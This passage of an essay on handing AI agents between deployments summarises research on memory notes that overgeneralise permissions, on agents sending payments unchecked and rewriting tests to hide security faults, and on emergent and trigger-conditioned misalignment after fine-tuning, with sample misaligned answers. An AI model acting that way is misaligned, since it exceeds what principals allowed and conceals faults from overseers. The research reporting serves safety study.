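| Dog found the powder when it was there | 93.6% | 46.7% |
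| Dog ran out of time without completing a search or alerting | 2.7% | 53.3% |
| Dog alerted after sniffing the port with the powder | 97.8% | 98.1% |

Dogs that put their noses in the right port almost always alerted, however rare the powder was. Dogs missed the powder because they had stopped looking for it, so a low score did not mean that they had lost the skill. The same was true of the dogs that found nothing for a new handler.

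All 18 shelter dogs recovered in the first session after the researchers restored the powder to 90% of trials. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues report that in the school experiment, the dogs with no earlier finds caught up after six searches with planted explosives. Gazit and colleagues' dogs had not fully recovered after 12 sessions. The difference may be partly due to how much there was to find, since the shelter dogs had 36 chances per session to earn food, while the dogs on the path had one explosive a day. The shelter dogs had also spent only five sessions with few targets.

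Dogs can also learn in advance to keep searching when finds are rare. DeChant, Aviles-Rosa and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing odor detection performance after training with progressively leaner schedules*, used the same 18 dogs. For half the dogs, the researchers lowered the share of trials with powder from 90% to 20% in steps of ten percentage points, moving each dog down a step only when it was at least 85% accurate. The other dogs stayed at 90%. When all the dogs then worked in the other room with powder in 10% of trials, the prepared dogs were 91% accurate and the rest 60%. The 91% excludes one prepared dog that had largely stopped working in both rooms, so the method doesn't suit every animal.

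The researchers repeated the test with 23 certified explosives dogs, which averaged 67% accuracy when targets first became rare. After a few days of training, the dogs that had practised with fewer and fewer targets reached 93%, compared with 82% for those that had practised with frequent targets. Both groups improved, so practice with the equipment probably explains some of the gain, but gradually reducing the number of targets added to it.

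Giving the dogs more rewards did not clearly help. In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, II*, the same laboratory gave dogs free food after about two thirds of trials, whatever they had done. Any improvement was too small to be statistically significant, and the dogs tended to give more false alerts. A tone they had learned to associate with food did not improve their accuracy either. The dogs seem to need evidence that searching works, which free food doesn't provide.

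The same process can therefore hide both a useful skill and an unwanted fear. A bomb dog that moves to a quiet post may stop searching there within days, although it would still find explosives elsewhere. A dog that has become calm about slammed doors in its new home may still fear them in other places. Whoever takes over such a dog should arrange occasional finds at the new post if the skill still matters, and should test the fear in unfamiliar places and after a break. Similarly, a retrained language model can behave differently outside the setting in which it was retrained.

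## What an agent carries over in its memory

Most deployed agents bring mostly text to a new posting. A new principal can read that text, whereas a dog's new owner can only guess what the dog remembers. But reading it may not be enough, because in several experiments from 2026, notes that looked accurate and harmless changed agents' behaviour in settings very different from the one where the agents wrote them.

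### From an event to a note to an action

The night staff's request not to be woken before the agent cut off a suspicious account could affect the library in four steps.

1. The agent receives the request during one night shift.
2. It writes a note: "Staff don't want to confirm account lockouts."
3. Months later, a session at the library loads the note with the rest of the memory folder.
4. A reader fails to log in six times, and the agent locks her account without asking a librarian.

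The night staff's permission covered only suspicious accounts, at night, in that hospital. The agent lost this scope when it wrote its note, which covers lockouts in general. Liang and colleagues call this write-time overgeneralisation. The agent could also have written a careful note that mentioned the night shift and the hospital, then acted on it at the library anyway, which they call read-time overgeneralisation.

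Suppose that an agent can either act at once or check first. Acting at once is right in a setting c₀ and harmful everywhere else. The agent can store this lesson in two ways:

m_full = (act, c₀)

m_gist = (act, ·)

The dot stands for any setting. An agent that follows its notes exactly will act at once only in c₀ if it has the first note, and in every setting if it has the second. Losing the condition raises its rate of harmful actions from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the probability that the next situation x is outside c₀. Checking the second note against what happened in c₀ would not reveal a mistake, because the remembered action is still correct there. An agent that had the first note but still acted at once outside c₀ would be overgeneralising when it reads the note.

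A handover changes that probability abruptly. If 95% of the hospital's lockout decisions fell within c₀, the shortened note would cause harm in the other 5%, perhaps for months before anyone noticed. At the library, every decision falls outside c₀, so in this simplified model the same note is always wrong.

### Permissions from small chores

Liang and colleagues tested how far a permission spreads by giving models 20 small coding tasks, such as deleting a stale to-do file or revoking an unused access token. When a model asked for confirmation, a scripted user gave one of six replies like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the task and wrote a note for future sessions.

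In a fresh session, the model then received the note and one of 300 simulated tasks with much higher stakes. In 200 of them, the details contained a reason to consult the user before acting. In the other 100, an optional check would reveal a problem. Another model rated the stakes of the chores at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the later tasks at 9.

With no memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in under 1% of episodes. With their own notes in memory, the rate rose to 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The notes all came from coding, but they had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks. In one case, a user waived confirmation for deleting some test results, and Sonnet 4.6 noted that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". Sonnet 4.6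 sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials with that note in memory and in none without it.

Much of the spread happened when the models wrote the notes. A judge model compared 599 notes with the original instructions and rated 93% of them broader. But even notes rated at or below the middle of its breadth scale led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest notes. A librarian who read the hospital's notes and deleted only the sweeping ones could therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

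Raw transcripts keep the original setting, so any harm they cause arises when the agent reads them. They raised the two models' rate of unsafe actions to between 10% and 60%, usually well below the rate with notes. But when the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of them harmful, transcripts did about as much harm as notes. The experiments don't show why.

Instructions about speed, which staff under attack must give often, also spread beyond the task they were given for. When users said "you should prioritize speed here" instead of telling the agent to skip confirmation, only 32 of 575 notes tied the instruction to that task. With these notes, Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions in 51% to 72% of episodes and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%.

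These experiments show that an agent can keep using a permission after the reason for it has ended, but they don't show whether an agent would apply a permission from dangerous work to safe work. It might do so even more readily, because an agent allowed to disconnect a hospital ward without asking could infer that it is certainly allowed to lock a library account. Or the library might look so different that the agent ignores the old permission. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out the failure and used short, scripted histories, so their percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents fail.

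### A correct repair in the wrong place

An agent can remember a procedure without the limits on when it applies, just as it can with a permission. Liang and colleagues had models repair out-of-date software tests, which are small programs that check whether other code works. In ten practice sessions, the code was correct and the models could not change it, so the right repair was to update the test. The models wrote this procedure in their notes.

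The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases. The failing test was correct, and the code that the models could not change had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. The right response was to leave the test alone and report the fault. With notes from the practice sessions, four of the five Claude models often rewrote the test so that it no longer detected the fault. The table compares this result with the effect of permission notes on everyday tasks.

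| Model | Unsafe actions, no memory | Unsafe actions, permission note | Faults hidden, no memory | Faults hidden, repair note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 79.0% | 11.0% | 78.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 57.6% | 12.0% | 76.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% | 82.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 16.1% | 5.0% | 41.2% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

The notes had little measured effect on Fable 5, the strongest of the five, though its figures somewhat understate the effect. ImpossibleBench's tests contradict the specification, so a model can pass only by cheating. On that benchmark, the repair notes raised Fable 5's cheating rate from 18% to 19% and Opus 4.8's from 29% to 74%. Among only the runs it finished, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%. In the safeguard cases, Fable 5's safety filter ended 39% of the sessions with notes, and the researchers counted those as sessions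 in which it hid nothing.

Greater ability does not reliably protect a model. The newer and stronger Sonnet and Opus models showed larger increases in cheating on ImpossibleBench. *The Compliance Trap* (Chen, Bai and Yuille, 2026) found a related pattern in five other models that were given plausible but wrong advice for tasks on websites. Each model followed the advice at the first step in 63% to 72% of cases. On the tasks where they followed it, the strongest model's success rate fell from 49% to 24%, while the weakest model's fell only from 23% to 21%. A more capable model has more to lose when it follows bad advice. The researchers chose tasks that were sensitive to memory, so the average loss over all tasks would be smaller.

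### Suspicion after a costly mistake

Another experiment by Liang and colleagues is closer to the move from hospital to library, because it starts with harm from a missed error. Users told the model about a setback that lax feedback had caused, such as a failed exam or a report that someone approved without checking, and complained that they had been reassured when they needed correction. The model wrote a note and then, in a new session, reviewed short arguments on other subjects, all of them sound.

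Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 1% of the sound arguments without memory and in 60% with the notes. For the other models, the rate rose from no more than 4% without memory to 65% for Sonnet 5, 46% for Opus 4.8 and 54% for Fable 5. Fable 5 had resisted the permission and repair notes, but these notes still made it suspicious. In one example, Opus 4.7 had a note from a conversation in which a student asked for strict marking. It accused a business argument of attacking a straw man, but praised the same passage when it had no memory.

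The effect was smaller where the model had to give a definite grade. All five models marked down strong solutions to math olympiad problems, but the largest average drop was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Notes could also make the models too lenient. After users had asked for kindness during a difficult time, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21%. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) likewise found that truthful memories from ordinary conversations raised the rate of sycophantic failures, in which a model wrongly agrees with the user, from 19% to 37–45%.

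The hospital's agent might similarly come to see every library reader who mistypes a password as an intruder. But the experiment involved one conversation, not 18 months of attacks, and the models wrote criticism, which does less harm than locking an account. The principal also stayed the same throughout the experiment, and the student had asked for strictness, unlike the library's readers, who never asked to be treated with suspicion.

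Two studies of defensive memory are more reassuring. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that writes itself rules after jailbreaks (prompts that try to make a model ignore its safety training). After facing four families of attack, the system refused 9.6% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The refusals came from a component that misclassified phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks. *Membrane* (2026) reports that adding a safety memory to a screening program cut false refusals by more than 40% on two sets of harmless prompts, while the share of harmful prompts it blocked stayed at about 90%.

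A memory formed under attack therefore doesn't necessarily make a system much more suspicious. But both systems were built to tell attacks from harmless requests, and the tests used single prompts. An agent that writes its own notes and can lock accounts might do worse, especially at a help desk, where people have good reason to ask harmless questions that can sound like attacks, such as how to kill a process.

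### Permissions and preferences over many updates

Liang and colleagues' agents wrote their permission notes in a single session. An agent in a long posting revises its notes repeatedly, and each revision could introduce an error about what is permitted. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) measured this in simulated purchasing, finance and cybersecurity work where nobody tried to deceive the models. One model kept notes on who was allowed to do what as the rules changed. A second model saw only those notes and decided whether to carry out a request.

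In one case, a manager allows a buyer to spend up to $6,000 on lunches and coffee from a caterer, then narrows the permission to lunches. Later, a purchasing system with no authority to change the permission lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The first model copies that category into its notes as if it were part of the permission. When someone requests $6,000 of reception refreshments, the second model places the order.

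How the notes were updated mattered more than their format. When one model wrote structured notes once, from the full history, a second model working from those notes took unauthorised actions on 0.8% of the requests that should have been refused. When the first model instead updated the same kind of notes step by step, without rereading the earlier history, the rate was 27.7%. In cybersecurity, the rates were 0.6% and 10.5%. Once the notes contained a false permission, the second model acted on it in 99% of trials.

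Rebuilding the notes from the full history helped only briefly. In one purchasing test, 2.5% of forbidden requests went through when the model rebuilt its notes after the last misleading message, but 48.1% went through when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A hospital that wanted to hand over a reliable list of permissions would do better to write a new one from the original records than to edit the agent's latest notes. Telling the model to record only what an authorised person had approved was not a reliable alternative, because it reduced unauthorised actions in purchasing and finance but roughly doubled them in cybersecurity.

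Existing memory systems also lose the scope of what they store. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited two of them, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Of the stored suggestions that users had never accepted, the systems recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed. OpenJarvis kept the stated limits on only 4% to 11% of suggestions that had them, and Hermes kept outdated values in 27% to 47% of cases. If the agent once suggested blocking all foreign logins and nobody at the hospital replied, it might arrive at the library with that suggestion recorded as hospital policy.

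Researchers have given little attention to the permissions stored in an agent's memory. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that only 72 dealt with authority. The survey describes permissions that gradually broaden, pass from one user to another or remain after consent has lapsed.

A former principal's preferences can also cause trouble, although agents do not always act on them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes a user who likes to decide quickly once a workable option appears, and agents may wrongly apply that preference to a decision several people share. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems. Memory in files helped agents choose how to assist a user, but the agents also used preferences in situations where they did not apply. Agents with systems that searched a store for relevant entries did no better than agents with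 no memory. Even when given the right preference, a model often kept to its default way of interacting. Some of the hospital staff's preferences may therefore have no effect at the library, even if the notes carry over intact.

An old rule can also produce new evidence for itself. Suppose the hospital's notes lead the agent to lock 40 library accounts in its first week, and it logs each one as a suspicious login. When it later draws lessons from those logs, it may conclude that the library is under attack. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction and point out that deleting the original rule doesn't remove the records and rules that came from it. They found an association between earlier and later faulty rules, which doesn't prove that this loop occurs.

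Researchers also tested an agent that keeps records of what happened, works out guidance from them for each task, and then discards the guidance. With one model, this agent succeeded at 96% of simulated household tasks, compared with 85% when it stored its rules permanently. Misleading records can still affect later guidance, but no rule stays in memory after the task that prompted it.

### Habits from another model

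If the library changes the agent's model but keeps its full history, the new model also inherits examples of how the old one worked. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, replaced one model with another partway through series of linked tasks, such as buying six compatible products within a budget or planning a group trip. The new model received the full record of the old one's reasoning and actions. Choi and colleagues measured how far its behaviour moved towards the old model's:

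shift = (v_XY − v_Y) / (v_X − v_Y)

Here v_X is the old model's average on some behaviour and v_Y is the new model's, each working from its own history. v_XY is the new model's average after it inherits the old model's history. A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the new model behaves just like the old one.

When each model worked from its own history, Qwen3.5-4B used 3.82 words per product search and the larger Qwen3.5-27B used 8.18. After inheriting the smaller model's history, the larger model used about 4.47, which is about 85% of the way to the smaller model's figure. It also mentioned checking and verifying less often, at almost the same rate as the smaller model.

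Whether inherited habits helped or hurt depended on which model they came from. Weaker models generally did better with a stronger model's history than with their own, and stronger models did worse with a weaker model's. Choi and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared only runs in which both histories contained the same successes and failures, so the previous model's mistakes cannot fully explain it.

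Summarising the history before the swap weakened the transfer of habits. The larger Qwen model's shift in search length fell from 0.85 to 0.46. When it inherited the small model's history, its average success rate rose from 23.7% with the full record to 29.9% with a summary, though it still did better with its own history. Summarising hurt the small model, which succeeded in 28.6% of tasks with the larger model's full history but only 14.7% with a summary. When models alternated several times, summarising only the weaker model's sessions worked better in all 16 comparisons than passing on every session in full.

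Choi and colleagues found that summaries carried less over than full records, but in Liang and colleagues' study, notes usually did more harm than transcripts. This is probably because the studies tracked different kinds of carry-over. A summary leaves out most of the examples that show a way of searching, while a note can keep a permission without the circumstances that limited it. Condensing the hospital's 18 months of logs into a few pages would probably weaken habits that appear only in examples, and might turn occasional permissions into firm rules.

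### Where inherited memory helps

An agent's memories from one kind of work often help a little with another. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on each of six benchmarks, giving it memories only from the other five. Its average success rate was 52.3% without memory, 53.4% with raw records of commands and results, and 56.0% with short general lessons. On two benchmarks, the raw records made it do worse than having no memory. The useful lessons were mostly about method, such as inspecting files before changing them and checking the result afterwards.

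General wording made these lessons useful elsewhere, but it also made Liang and colleagues' permission notes dangerous. A routine for checking one's own work suits almost any job, whereas a permission depends on who gave it and a suspicion depends on how common attackers are. The library can reasonably keep the hospital's method for tracing a failed login while dropping the assumptions made there about who is probably behind one.

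Memory can also move between users if the agent keeps revising it. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) swapped lessons between two simulated users, one who mostly needed help with email and news and one who mostly wanted games and music. Agents answered 72.0% of requests correctly with no memory, 75.0% with the other user's lessons left unchanged, 78.5% when they kept updating those lessons, and 78.0% when they built up lessons from scratch for their own user. Inherited lessons did no lasting damage, but agents that kept updating them did barely better than agents that started fresh. None of the tasks tested permissions or suspicion.

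The gain may also depend on the model. *Memory Transplants for LLM Agents* moved memories from programming tasks to mathematics problems. When the agent could look up the old memories but not add to them, it did little better than with no memories. Across the experiments, the weaker of two small models gained up to 15 percentage points and the stronger up to seven. A library that runs a strong model may therefore lose less skill by leaving old notes behind than one that runs a weaker model.

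People can sort an agent's memories by scope when it changes context, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed with *MemoSync*, a tool for software developers. MemoSync labels each memory as belonging to a person, a project or a single session. When a developer starts a new project, it proposes memories to carry over for the developer to review. In a study with 132 participants, those who used MemoSync did better work than those who relied on automatic memory or maintained a file of rules themselves, and they did not report a heavier workload.

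Those participants worked on both projects, so they knew why each rule existed. A librarian who reads "skip confirmation for lockouts" can't tell whether it was hospital policy or one tired nurse's request. The hospital's staff would have to label the notes before handing the agent over.

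## What fine-tuning leaves in the weights

The hospital's staff can label an agent's notes before a handover, but not its weights. If a security team fine-tuned the agent on its own logs, the effects are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read as sentences, so the library would have to test the agent to discover them.

### Why one lesson changes other responses

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model an input x, such as an alert about failed logins, together with the response y that it should produce, such as locking the account. Each training step moves the weights θ slightly in the direction that makes this response more likely:

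θ′ = θ + η ∇log π_θ(y | x)

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability of the response, ∇ marks the direction in which a change of weights raises its logarithm fastest, and η is the size of the step. The model uses the same weights for everything else it does, so the step also affects the probability of another response y′ to another input x′:

change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η ∇log π_θ(y′ | x′) · ∇log π_θ(y | x)

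The product on the right is large and positive when both responses depend on the same weights in the same way. Locking a hospital account and locking a library account probably share internal features (patterns of activity in the network), such as one that represents a suspicious login. Training on the first would then make the second more likely, even though no library appeared in the training data. If the product is near zero, the second response hardly changes. Nobody can work this out in advance for every response that matters, so researchers train models and test how their responses change.

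### The insecure code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the response was code with a security hole, without comment or warning. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, but the fine-tuned model did so more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

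The researchers then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers called for AI to enslave humans, and one suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment.

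Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply with them but did not corrupt its answers to innocent questions. The control most relevant to a handover used the same insecure code, but the users explicitly asked for it, for example to use in teaching. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind a response matters as well as its content. A referee in the journal's *Peer Review File* suggested a simpler explanation, that the mention of teaching is a strong harmless cue that outweighs the rest.

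On either explanation, the hospital's agent has better prospects than the model trained to write insecure code, because it had good reasons to lock accounts. But the training examples have to include those reasons. If the security team cut the logs down to pairs of failed logins and lockouts, the examples would show an assistant locking people out without explanation.

The headline rates also call for some caution. The referee noted that on a larger set of questions fixed in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. A follow-up study that Betley and colleagues cite found that the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. A few bad decisions in 18 months of hospital logs are therefore unlikely to cause this kind of misalignment.

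The model may represent both insecure code and advice about hitmen as the conduct of a malicious character, though the two seem to have little in common. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, looked for such a representation in an open model, Qwen2.5-32B, and found a direction in its internal activity that partly controls how often it gives misaligned answers. Removing this direction from a badly misaligned model cut the rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. Adding it to a related model that had never had the harmful training raised the rate to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions.

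The rate of misaligned answers also depended on the training method. Although an adapter is easy to remove, training one on insecure code led to misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning is not generally safer, though, since it led to misaligned answers about 19% of the time when the training data consisted of bad medical advice.

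### How strongly a habit spreads

A hospital might hope to limit the spread by training its agent more gently. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that this mostly weakens the habit everywhere. They trained five open models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one subject and measured the same habit in other subjects. The two rates followed a simple rule:

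Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the share of responses that show the habit in the trained subject, and p_other is the share in another subject. Φ⁻¹ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. If α is −1 and β is 0.5, a habit that appears in 50% of responses in the trained subject will appear in 16% in the other. If more training raises the first figure to 84%, the second rises to 31%.

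For each pair of subjects, models of different makes and sizes fell close to the same line. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mainly moved a model along that line, so reducing spread this way also reduced learning. The line was less reliable for models not used to fit it, especially for unsafe advice.

The choice of which layers of the network to train affected how far unsafe advice spread to other subjects. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers on unsafe medical advice, β for do-it-yourself advice was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when they trained only the first three. But flattery was about as common in new subjects as in the trained one, whichever layers they trained. Suspicion of outsiders is also a way of treating people, so it might spread as flattery does, but the study did not test it.

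### Habits tied to signs of the old posting

A habit can also stay hidden until something in the prompt resembles the training data. Betley and colleagues produced models that misbehaved only when a user's message contained a particular trigger. In related earlier work, 97% of the training examples were normal and the other 3% were harmful and contained a trigger. That contrast might have taught the model to behave differently when the trigger was present.

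In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) removed the contrast by training three open models only on harmful advice. Every training prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between start and end tags. Saxena then asked the models the eight general questions with and without that instruction.

| Subject of the harmful advice | Model | Misaligned without trigger | Misaligned with trigger |
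|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% |
| Medicine | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% |
| Medicine | Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% |
| Sports | Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.5% | 25.0% |
| Sports | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3% | 8.8% |
| Sports | Gemma 3 12B | 2.5% | 26.3% |
| Finance | Qwen 2.5 14B | 16.3% | 40.0% |
| Finance | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 21.3% |
| Finance | Gemma 3 12B | 6.3% | 32.5% |

When the medical training data had no trigger, 9.5% to 23.5% of answers were misaligned. Adding a trigger therefore confined nearly all of the medical effect to prompts that contained it, even though the models had seen no good behaviour to compare it with. Misalignment from the finance training appeared much more often without the trigger. Saxena attributes this to the overlap between financial ideas, such as risk and return, and general knowledge.

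The trigger did not have to be exact. Two rewordings of the instruction about tags still produced misaligned answers 11.2% and 10.0% of the time, about half the original rate. Another model was trained on harmful advice with an instruction to begin each response with "it looks like a duck". That instruction then produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time, and changing the phrase to "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8% of the time. An agent that behaves well in ordinary tests may therefore have conditional misalignment, bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles its earlier training.

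A habit from the hospital could thus spread to everything the agent does, or appear only when something signals the hospital. It is more likely to spread if the training examples had no consistent marker, as in the original insecure code experiment, and more likely to stay contained if every example had one, especially when the subject of the examples is far from the new work. Many cases will probably fall in between. The model trained on insecure code, for example, misbehaved on general questions, but more often when it had to format its answers like code.

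The hospital's logs would have plenty of markers. For example, every session might begin with the same system prompt, and every alert might have the same layout. A new system prompt at the library would remove one of these markers, so the agent might book rooms and explain printers without showing the old habit. But the habit is most likely to return when the agent checks logins, because that task belongs to both jobs and a reader's failed logins could arrive in the same kind of alert as the old attacks. Saxena's results don't show how likely this is, because he tested general questions, not questions about the subject of the training without the trigger.

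### When the training examples show good conduct

These experiments trained models on misconduct, whereas the hospital's agent was right to lock suspicious accounts. But good or harmless behaviour can spread too. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names led it to behave in other ways reminiscent of the 19th century.

Liu and colleagues rely on this kind of spread in their method, which trains an agent overnight on the day's work. An auxiliary model first corrects the agent's attempts, and the agent learns from the corrected versions. In a second stage, the auxiliary model repairs the earliest faulty step in an attempt, the agent continues from there, and the contrast between the original and repaired attempts is used for further training. The agent retained its user's preferences from day to day and applied them to new kinds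 of task, even when the prompt gave no hint of them. This was a benefit because the user in the experiment never changed. If an agent were trained this way at a hospital, the night staff's preferences could enter its weights, and it could still apply them when later working for librarians.

Acceptable training can also change traits nobody meant to change. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened 24 traits one at a time in three models, using prompts, examples and two kinds of training. Other traits typically shifted about a quarter as much as the intended one. Supervised training for cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, in units of roughly one standard deviation. It also made the models less agreeable and less caring towards users, the opposite of what we would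 expect from human psychology.

The researchers ran each combination only once, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both of these increases appeared in all three models. Such effects are hard to predict. Claude Opus 5.5 was right at most 64% of the time about whether a trait would rise, fall or stay the same. Training other models the same way gave better predictions, so a hospital could learn something from a trial on a cheaper model before fine-tuning its own agent.

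Fine-tuning a model on security data can make the model itself less secure. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on such data scored up to 92.5% on a test of security knowledge. But they also became more likely to disclose sensitive information and more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. This may be partly because the training data imitated malicious material.

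But even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which two chat models gave more harmful responses after training on general-purpose instructions. Adding safety examples to the training data does not reliably prevent this. *DataRx* (2026) reports that such examples helped some combinations of model and task but had little effect on others or made them worse.

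Military training had milder effects in one case. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open OpenAI model on 1.6 million questions and answers drawn from military documents, then compared it with the original on six general benchmarks at three levels of reasoning effort. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a statistically significant loss, in school mathematics at the lowest effort, which is about as many as chance alone would produce. The company that fine-tuned the model also ran the tests. It had done more than 40 training runs and used a very small learning rate, so a less careful team might do worse.

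That training taught facts and did little to change conduct. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* that the original model refused 97.0% of a set of military questions written to provoke refusals, and the military version still refused 96.7%. Training the hospital's agent on the library's handbook might similarly teach it the loan periods without changing how readily it locks accounts. But *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later harmless fine-tuning can erase a trained behaviour while leaving abilities intact.

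None of these studies trained a model on justified emergency conduct and then gave it calm work. They make it likely that such conduct would spread to some degree, but they don't show how often the agent would lock out an innocent reader.

### General skills lost in training

Fine-tuning can also remove abilities that the library wants, a loss researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much the model loses depends heavily on the training method. The main alternative to supervised fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own responses and training makes the ones that score well more likely.

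In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task by each method, then tested them on other tasks, including mathematics and two safety tests. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain on task | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain on task | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
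|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

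Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting mainly because it trains on the model's own current responses. Supervised training still caused severe forgetting when the model had generated all the responses before training began, but little or none when the model generated new ones at the start of each round. A hospital that fine-tuned its agent once on 18 months of old logs would be using the kind of responses that caused severe forgetting, even though the agent had written them all.

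Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model from its original behaviour on the new task:

distance = E_{x∼τ}[KL(π₀ ‖ π)]

Here π₀ is the original model, π is the trained one, and KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over inputs x from the new task τ. In the language model experiments, a curve based on this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition task, supervised training on correct answers chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than the method. A hospital could also track this distance on its own security tasks without listing every other skill the agent might need later.

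Reinforcement learning has drawbacks too. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that it preserved more of a small model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but taught the new task more slowly. Over a long period, it can also cause forgetting, as Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) showed in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*. As a model improves, it gets different problems right, which keeps changing what it learns from, and it can lose older abilities as a result.

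To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected successful solutions from a reinforcement learning run and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. For a small Llama model on programming tasks, success fell an average of 12.4 points below the best level reached on each problem when the solutions were in order, and 4.3 points when they were shuffled. Final success rates were 53.2% and 57.0%, respectively. Mixing earlier solutions back into the ordered training reduced these drops in all six settings tested. An agent that trained every night at the hospital would also learn from its work in order, so a long run of attacks could erase some of what it had learned in quieter months unless the training repeated some of that earlier work.

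A training method that preserves old skills does not necessarily keep new habits from spreading. Hunter and colleagues found that unintended traits shifted by a similar fraction of the intended change under every method they tried, including reinforcement learning, though the affected traits often differed between methods. The library could therefore receive an agent that can still do everything it could before the hospital trained it, but treats people differently.

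## Why an alarm set for danger misfires in ordinary work

The hospital's agent could treat library readers as intruders even if its training and notes contained no mistakes. Suppose it is well calibrated at the hospital, so that 90% of the events it rates 90% likely to be hostile really are hostile. Those ratings are correct only for the hospital's base rate, which is the share of all events the agent sees there that are real attacks. Attacks are much rarer at the library, so the same ratings are much too high there.

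### The same alarm in two places

Suppose an alarm sounds for 95% of hostile events (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 95% of harmless ones (its specificity). If 20% of events at the hospital are hostile, 10,000 events include 2,000 hostile ones and 8,000 harmless ones. The alarm sounds for 1,900 of the hostile events and 400 of the harmless ones, so about 83% of alarms are right.

If 0.1% of events at the library are hostile, 10,000 events include ten attacks. The alarm sounds for nine or ten of them and for about 500 harmless events, so only about 2% of alarms are right. The alarm still distinguishes attacks from harmless events as well as before, but almost all events are now harmless.

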